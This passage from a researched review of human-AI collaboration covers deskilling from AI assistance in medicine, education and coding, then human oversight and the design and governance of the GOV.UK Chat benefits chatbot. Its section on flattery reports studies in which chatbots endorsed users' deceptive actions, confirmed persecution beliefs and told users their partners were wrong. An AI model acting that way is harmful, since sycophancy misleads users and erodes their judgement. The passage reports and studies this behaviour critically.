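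Both findings may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become used to waiting for it to highlight something, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss fades after the AI is removed. If so, it is more a lapse in attention than a lost skill, but it would still matter to a patient examined while the software was down. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in spotting small ones.

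### Learning with the answer available

People who are still learning a skill risk more from AI assistance than experts do. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high school students, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed as a tutor, or without AI. The tutor drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

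Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with an AI tutor did 127% better. In a later test without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely prevented this loss, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that tutor users only matched the students who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

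Even a short session with AI can reduce people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with help from GPT-5. The chatbot had the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

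In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. Part of that gap came from an acknowledged flaw in the design. The experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by asking the AI. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people gave up on a problem no longer was.

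How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who chose not to use it solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose their own approach, so those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

### Coding skills

Similar differences appear among programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group scored 17% lower, or nearly two letter grades. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a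 lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of working with AI.

| What the developer did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
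| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 24 minutes | 86% |

Developers who delegated the whole task to the AI saved a few minutes at most. Those who had the AI repeatedly fix errors were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz, which suggests that struggling with errors is important to learning. But each group had only about four people, and the developers chose how to work, so the table is more useful as a source of ideas for training than as proof that any method works.

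Whether the lost knowledge matters depends on what a developer will have to do. The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, and deliberately left out writing code from memory. Developers can look up a forgotten command in seconds, but they can't check what an AI has written unless they can read code and find errors, and automation increasingly leaves that checking to people.

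Longer-term evidence is less certain but suggests a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps elite programmers use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practice, or perhaps the contests select people who would have improved anyway.

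In the survey of developers behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% said AI had significantly helped them learn, and 64% named declining skills as a problem. Both can be true, since a developer can learn about many new tools while getting worse at solving problems unaided. People may also misjudge their own progress. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. An employer who wants to know whether staff are learning therefore has to test them without AI.

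### Flattery and the user's own judgement

People can lose some agency by letting a chatbot decide what they believe or want, even if they keep all their professional skills. Flattery makes this more likely. Ordinary training can encourage flattery because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

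In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering chatbot left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that follows user ratings would therefore probably choose the flattering chatbot, even though it serves users worse.

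For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt values that were not their own, or act against their own values. In some, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it told a user that their partner was in the wrong, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged.

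Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases among them. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, which fits Cheng's result. The share of these conversations grew over time, but the researchers could not determine why.

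Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to think or do. Someone who asks for a complete message to a landlord may know what they want to say and just dislike writing. Asking for a complete message to end a marriage is more worrying if the user also asks the chatbot whether to end it. Agency depends on whether the user formed the goal, so the number of words the AI wrote is a poor measure of it.

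A chatbot could protect users' agency by asking what they think before giving an opinion, or by describing how the other person in a conflict might see it. Users may rate such answers lower at first, so developers could instead ask them a week later whether the advice helped, although few would probably reply.

### The case for removing the person

Decisions can be less accurate when a person can overrule an AI than when the AI decides alone. The lost accuracy matters little in spotting fake hotel reviews, but in medicine it can harm patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

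AI has improved a lot since then. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported that Microsoft's system had diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians. The system also had to choose which tests to order, and its choices had a lower estimated cost. Having it choose the tests partly answers an old complaint about such comparisons, that the AI is given a tidy summary of facts that a physician had to discover. But neither comparison involved real patients, who can be frightened, forgetful or unable to describe their pain. The result also doesn't show that the AI would outperform a physician who used it well.

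AI systems already perform some narrow tasks without human review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The system detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

One reason to have a person approve each AI decision is accountability. A patient can complain about a named, licensed physician, whereas responsibility for an AI's decision may be spread among its developer, the hospital and the staff who use it. This is a good argument for making somebody answerable, but it need not be the person who approves each decision. The law could hold the hospital or the developer liable, as the Munich court held Google liable for its AI summaries.

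People might also catch rare failures that don't show up in an AI's average accuracy. But they also overrule some right answers, so whether their review helps overall depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 200 patients in 1,000, and a physician corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the right diagnoses. The physician prevents 100 errors and adds 16. If a better AI misdiagnoses only 20 patients, the same physician, with the same rates of correcting and overruling, prevents 10 errors and adds about 20, so the review does more harm than good.

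That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 10 errors would have been fatal and the 20 new ones each lead to an unnecessary blood test, the review is well worth keeping. The argument from rare failures is therefore strongest where a few mistakes are catastrophic and a person can recognise them. It also gives hospitals a reason to preserve skills that staff seldom use. Bainbridge noted that people need those skills most when the machine fails.

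A person handling individual cases cannot see some of an AI system's failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the first a higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use. Finding it required statistics on many patients, which a hospital can collect whether or not a physician approves every prediction.

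In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives a reason to keep people involved that does not depend on their accuracy. He argues that workers replaced by machines lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI augments workers instead, employers still need them, so workers can insist on a share of what they help to produce. He also argues that businesses have too strong an incentive to automate, partly because the American tax system favours investing in machines over paying people.

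Preserving workers' bargaining power is a good reason to develop AI that makes people more productive or lets them do new things, as some of the Microsoft developers described, but a much weaker reason to let someone overrule an AI that is more often right. A patient should not have to accept a worse diagnosis to preserve a physician's bargaining power, and governments can protect workers more directly through taxes, public services or a share in the ownership of AI companies. But these protections are not automatic, and workers may find them harder to win once employers no longer need their labour.

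## How teams and institutions put the principles into practice

A team that accepts these principles still has to turn them into decisions about a particular product. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, is a useful example because its developers have published much of what they tested and changed, most fully in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). People ask the chatbot about topics such as tax, visas and benefits, and a wrong answer could cost someone money they are entitled to. It bases its answers on guidance from the government's website.

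### One chatbot through the design cycle

Each step of the human-centred design cycle should produce something that can change a decision. The table applies this to a chatbot that answers questions about benefits.

| Step | What the team produces | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Study the setting | A record of what people ask, where they get stuck and who helps them now | Whether to build a chatbot, rewrite a confusing web page or hire more advisers |
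| Specify needs | Requirements that the team can measure, and limits on scope | Which questions the chatbot should decline |
| Prototype | A rough working version | Which design to develop, or whether to start again |
| Test with users | Scored answers, task times and notes on what people did | Whether to release it, and to whom |
| Monitor after release | A log of errors and complaints | Whether to repair, restrict or withdraw it |

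Deciding not to build a system costs least at the start. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that some call centres handle around 100,000 calls a day, and that internal research suggested the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries, which is a good reason to try one. But some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could access their personal information, which the chatbot cannot do. If early research had shown that most callers needed this, the government would have done better to hire advisers.

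The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the team's requirements for the chatbot's answers. They had to follow the published guidance, address the question, be accurate and complete, stay consistent, and contain nothing inappropriate. Each new version had to improve at least one of these qualities without making another worse. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the team also decided that the chatbot would not try to give advice. It might explain how savings affect a benefit, for example, but not tell someone whether to claim. This limits the harm a wrong answer can do, but it leaves some users without the answer they most want.

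The first prototype dates from July 2023. The team later ran two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in a phone app with 641. It timed people on set tasks in 99 sessions, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 answers by hand. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because the chatbot could not interpret their question with confidence, so the team had it ask them to clarify. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated answers faster than the actual average of 10.7 seconds. Showing each answer as the model generates it would help, but the team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, and it has put accuracy ahead of speed.

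The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures hold for the same questions, then of every 100 people who ask an in-scope question, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get one that is wrong or incomplete, and 12 get none. The assessors judged answers against the standards of published guidance, so their scores do not measure whether anyone received the right benefit.

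The satisfaction figures are weaker. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the Government Digital Service lists only 45 responses for the app pilot, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The pilot also ran on Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so it left out anyone with an Android phone or no smartphone.

In March 2026 the team added the chatbot to the government's app without announcing it, to watch ordinary use before the public launch in May. More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in that time. Software monitors the live system and flags possible problems for staff to review. The chatbot tells people not to share personal information, and a filter removes any that they enter anyway. The filter is a sensible precaution, given that a reader who wanted help with a visa evidently included a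 passport number, since blanked out, in a public comment under the launch announcement.

In its published accounts, the team does not give an error rate at which it would restrict or withdraw the chatbot. Setting one before release would make monitoring more useful, because teams have strong reasons to explain away bad results after launching a product.

### What design guidelines add

A team can take some of its requirements from published guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines for Microsoft, grouped by when each applies. The table gives one from each group.

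| When it applies | Guideline | How a benefits chatbot could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| At first use | Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Say how often answers were wrong in testing |
| During use | Show contextually relevant information | Give the rules for the part of the UK where the user lives |
| When the system is wrong or unsure | Scope services when in doubt | Ask what the user means before answering |
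| Over time | Notify users about changes | Announce that the chatbot now covers a new benefit |

To test the guidelines, 49 people with experience of interface design or research each examined a feature, such as route planning or email filtering, in a popular product. Across 20 products they found 313 cases where a feature followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products often didn't explain why the system had done something. Amershi and colleagues then reworded guidelines that the testers had confused, and 11 other experts preferred the new wording in all but one case.

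These tests showed that the guidelines apply to many products and that designers can mostly understand them, but not that following them helps users make better decisions. This matters particularly for explanations, since heat maps did little to help clinicians notice a biased model's errors.

Generative models also break an older rule of interface design that the same action should have the same result. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) offers six principles with four strategies each. Three adapt existing concerns: designing responsibly, helping users form an accurate idea of how the system works, and encouraging them to rely on it only when they should. The others cover outputs that vary, users who want to shape or edit the output, and results that may be flawed or not what the user meant.

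The principles are more useful for some products than others. Seeing four different versions helps someone designing a poster, but a system that gives two different answers to the same question about benefits is defective. Weisz and colleagues leave designers to judge which principles apply. They also recommend slowing users down at important decisions, although experiments on cognitive forcing give this only mixed support.

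Eighteen practitioners at IBM looked for the principles in nine commercial products and found 286 examples. Two IBM design teams then used the principles in 90-minute workshops and produced 102 ideas for their own products. This is good evidence that the principles help designers think of improvements, but nobody tested whether those improvements helped users.

A long list of guidelines can also leave a team unsure where to start. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* now come with a workbook for deciding which ones to prioritise and how to implement them.

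### Governance by the team, the organisation and outsiders

Interface guidelines do not specify who investigates a failure or who can stop a release. In 2020 Shneiderman addressed these questions in 15 recommendations, five each for the team that builds a system, the organisation that employs the team, and outside bodies.

He wants teams to test for errors and bias, design interfaces that people can understand, and keep an audit trail similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For a benefits chatbot, the trail would store each question, the guidance the software found, the version of the model and the answer. If someone complained that the chatbot had misstated a savings limit, an investigator could tell whether the search had returned an outdated page or the model had misread a current one. The team would then know whether to fix the search or to change the model or its instructions. But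 the trail would also contain questions about people's health and finances, so the organisation would have to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

An organisation's leaders should commit publicly to safety, hire and train people accordingly, and hold regular reviews of failures and near misses, which are mistakes that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the chatbot drafts an answer with the wrong savings limit and a safety check blocks it. No user will complain, so the organisation learns about the weakness only if somebody reports it. Staff who expect blame for reporting a near miss will probably keep quiet. In American aviation, NASA runs a system for such reports and keeps the identities of the people who file them confidential.

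The outside bodies include regulators, auditors, insurers, campaign groups and professional associations. An insurer could refuse to cover a system that had no audit trail, and an auditor could certify that the organisation does what it claims. *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a formal impact assessment before an organisation deploys a system that affects people's opportunities, including in public services. Organisations would also report publicly, so that outsiders could make their own assessment.

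GOV.UK Chat has had some outside scrutiny. In an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister mentioned independent evaluation and named two organisations that helped build safeguards and attack the system to find its weaknesses. These were the AI Security Institute, which is part of the same government, and Anthropic, which supplies the model. Both know a lot about how chatbots fail, but neither is as independent as the auditors Shneiderman has in mind.

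Critics have called such practices luxuries that most teams can't afford, and doubted that managers under pressure from budgets and competitors would stay committed to them. Research Features, which summarises the recommendations, says that no industry is likely to implement all 15 and that researchers still have to validate each one. Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. A small team could start with the audit trail, because it needs good records to investigate failures, learn from near misses and support outside audits.

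### Voluntary frameworks and binding rules

Two widely used documents offer guidance on managing AI. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI to supplement its general framework for managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

| | Shneiderman's proposals | NIST's generative AI profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
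|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 15 recommendations | 12 risks, with more than 200 suggested actions | Requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections |
| Who checks | Regulators, auditors, insurers and others | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| Status | Voluntary, except where governments adopt them as rules | Voluntary | Voluntary, but an organisation must meet the requirements to claim that it conforms |

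NIST's profile is the most specific about generative models. The risks it lists include "confabulation", its term for hallucination, and problems in how people and AI work together, such as overreliance. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three that an organisation can be certified against. The certificate covers how the organisation is managed, not how accurate its products are, so a certified organisation could follow all its own procedures and still release a poor chatbot. Shneiderman gives outsiders the largest role and is the only one to include insurers.

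Customers can make a voluntary document binding by writing it into a contract. A government that buys a chatbot could require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to share its record of near misses. By contrast, the EU's rules on human oversight and disclosure (Articles 14 and 50 of the AI Act) are law, although the oversight rules do not apply yet.

NIST deliberately did not write its general framework as a checklist, so that many kinds of organisation could use it. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves teams without practical answers about who may overrule a system, on what evidence, and when to pass a problem to somebody else. A team can adopt the framework and still not know who may switch off a chatbot when it fails.

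### What teams do and what they skip

Suksakul and colleagues used diaries by two engineers at a software company to study how the company built a customer-support chatbot. They also interviewed eight AI experts. The engineers gathered requirements from managers, support staff and other engineers. They then built a prototype that answered from the company's manuals, and found that its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. In the new design, people wrote the troubleshooting steps, and support staff could update topics and record questions that the chatbot failed to resolve.

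The early discussions had not revealed this gap, but a rough prototype did, before any customer relied on the chatbot. Watching support staff at work might have revealed it sooner, since people often leave out steps when they describe their own jobs. Customers are not listed among the groups whose views the lead engineer had to reconcile. The engineers were describing their own project, though colleagues and an outside expert checked the diaries.

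Governance can also lag behind use. Bosch and colleagues found one ministry still writing its AI policies. Their other interviews suggest why one set of rules would suit few organisations. A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines said AI now generates 22% of its production code, while an architect of driver-assistance systems works to a target of one failure per 100 million hours. Bosch and colleagues therefore reject the usual "maturity" scales, on which more AI autonomy counts as progress. Most of the interviewees were senior engineers and managers, who may not know which checks their staff skip.

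Alzouby (2026) says in *From Human-Centered Design to Human-AI Collaboration* that technology companies tend to skip user research, such as field observation and usability studies, because it is slow and expensive. This opinion is based on coursework, not a survey of companies, but the incentive is real, and generative tools may strengthen it. A member of Alzouby's project team used one to produce a working version of a travel website, with the team's changes, without sketching it first. Some of the AI's designs looked polished but broke basic rules of usability. The same tools could let a team test five rough versions in the time it once took to build one, if managers use the saved time for testing.

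*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams get too little support in deciding whether to build a product at all. The practitioners studied had used Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which also helped them teach colleagues and communicate across professions. But they wanted more help with early ideas and with defining the problem, to avoid products that fail. Guidelines about screens and warnings come too late to help with this. None of these studies counted how often teams skip each step, so it is unclear which omission is the most common.

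### Participation without power

Critics object that organisations that involve users often want their approval more than their guidance. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder. She counted consultation as tokenism if officials could listen to people and then do as they pleased. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in 2020 and called the practice "participation-washing".

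GOV.UK Chat fits Arnstein's description of consultation. Its users influenced how it handles unclear questions, but the published accounts do not suggest that they had any say in whether the government should build it or spend the money on call centres instead. The government could fairly say that this choice belongs to ministers, who answer to Parliament and ultimately to voters. The argument is less convincing for the details of the service, because people who depend on a particular benefit are a small share of voters. Private companies cannot make this argument, because they do not answer to voters.

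Consultation can be valuable even when it gives people no power. When Amershi and colleagues asked testers to look for social bias in navigation apps, one saw no scope for it "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed a real fault, which was that the app assumed everyone walks at a healthy person's speed. But that tester had no authority to fix it, and critics object that the company remained free to ignore it.

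Defenders of participation want to involve people early enough to influence what gets built, pay them for their time, and let them make some of the decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 with an American charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped to build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. This let participants set the rule themselves instead of commenting on somebody else's. The method works best for narrow, repeated choices and would be much harder to apply to everything a chatbot might write.

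A panel of claimants and welfare advisers could have power over a few important decisions about a benefits chatbot. It might be able to delay a release if the accuracy of answers about disability benefits fell below a level agreed beforehand. Ministers could overrule the panel but would have to publish their reasons. The panel's powers should be limited because it may be unrepresentative, as with consultations about fairness measures, and because a delay would also hurt people whom the chatbot would have helped. The panel would also need to see the log of errors and near misses, or it would have to judge the chatbot from the developers' own summary.
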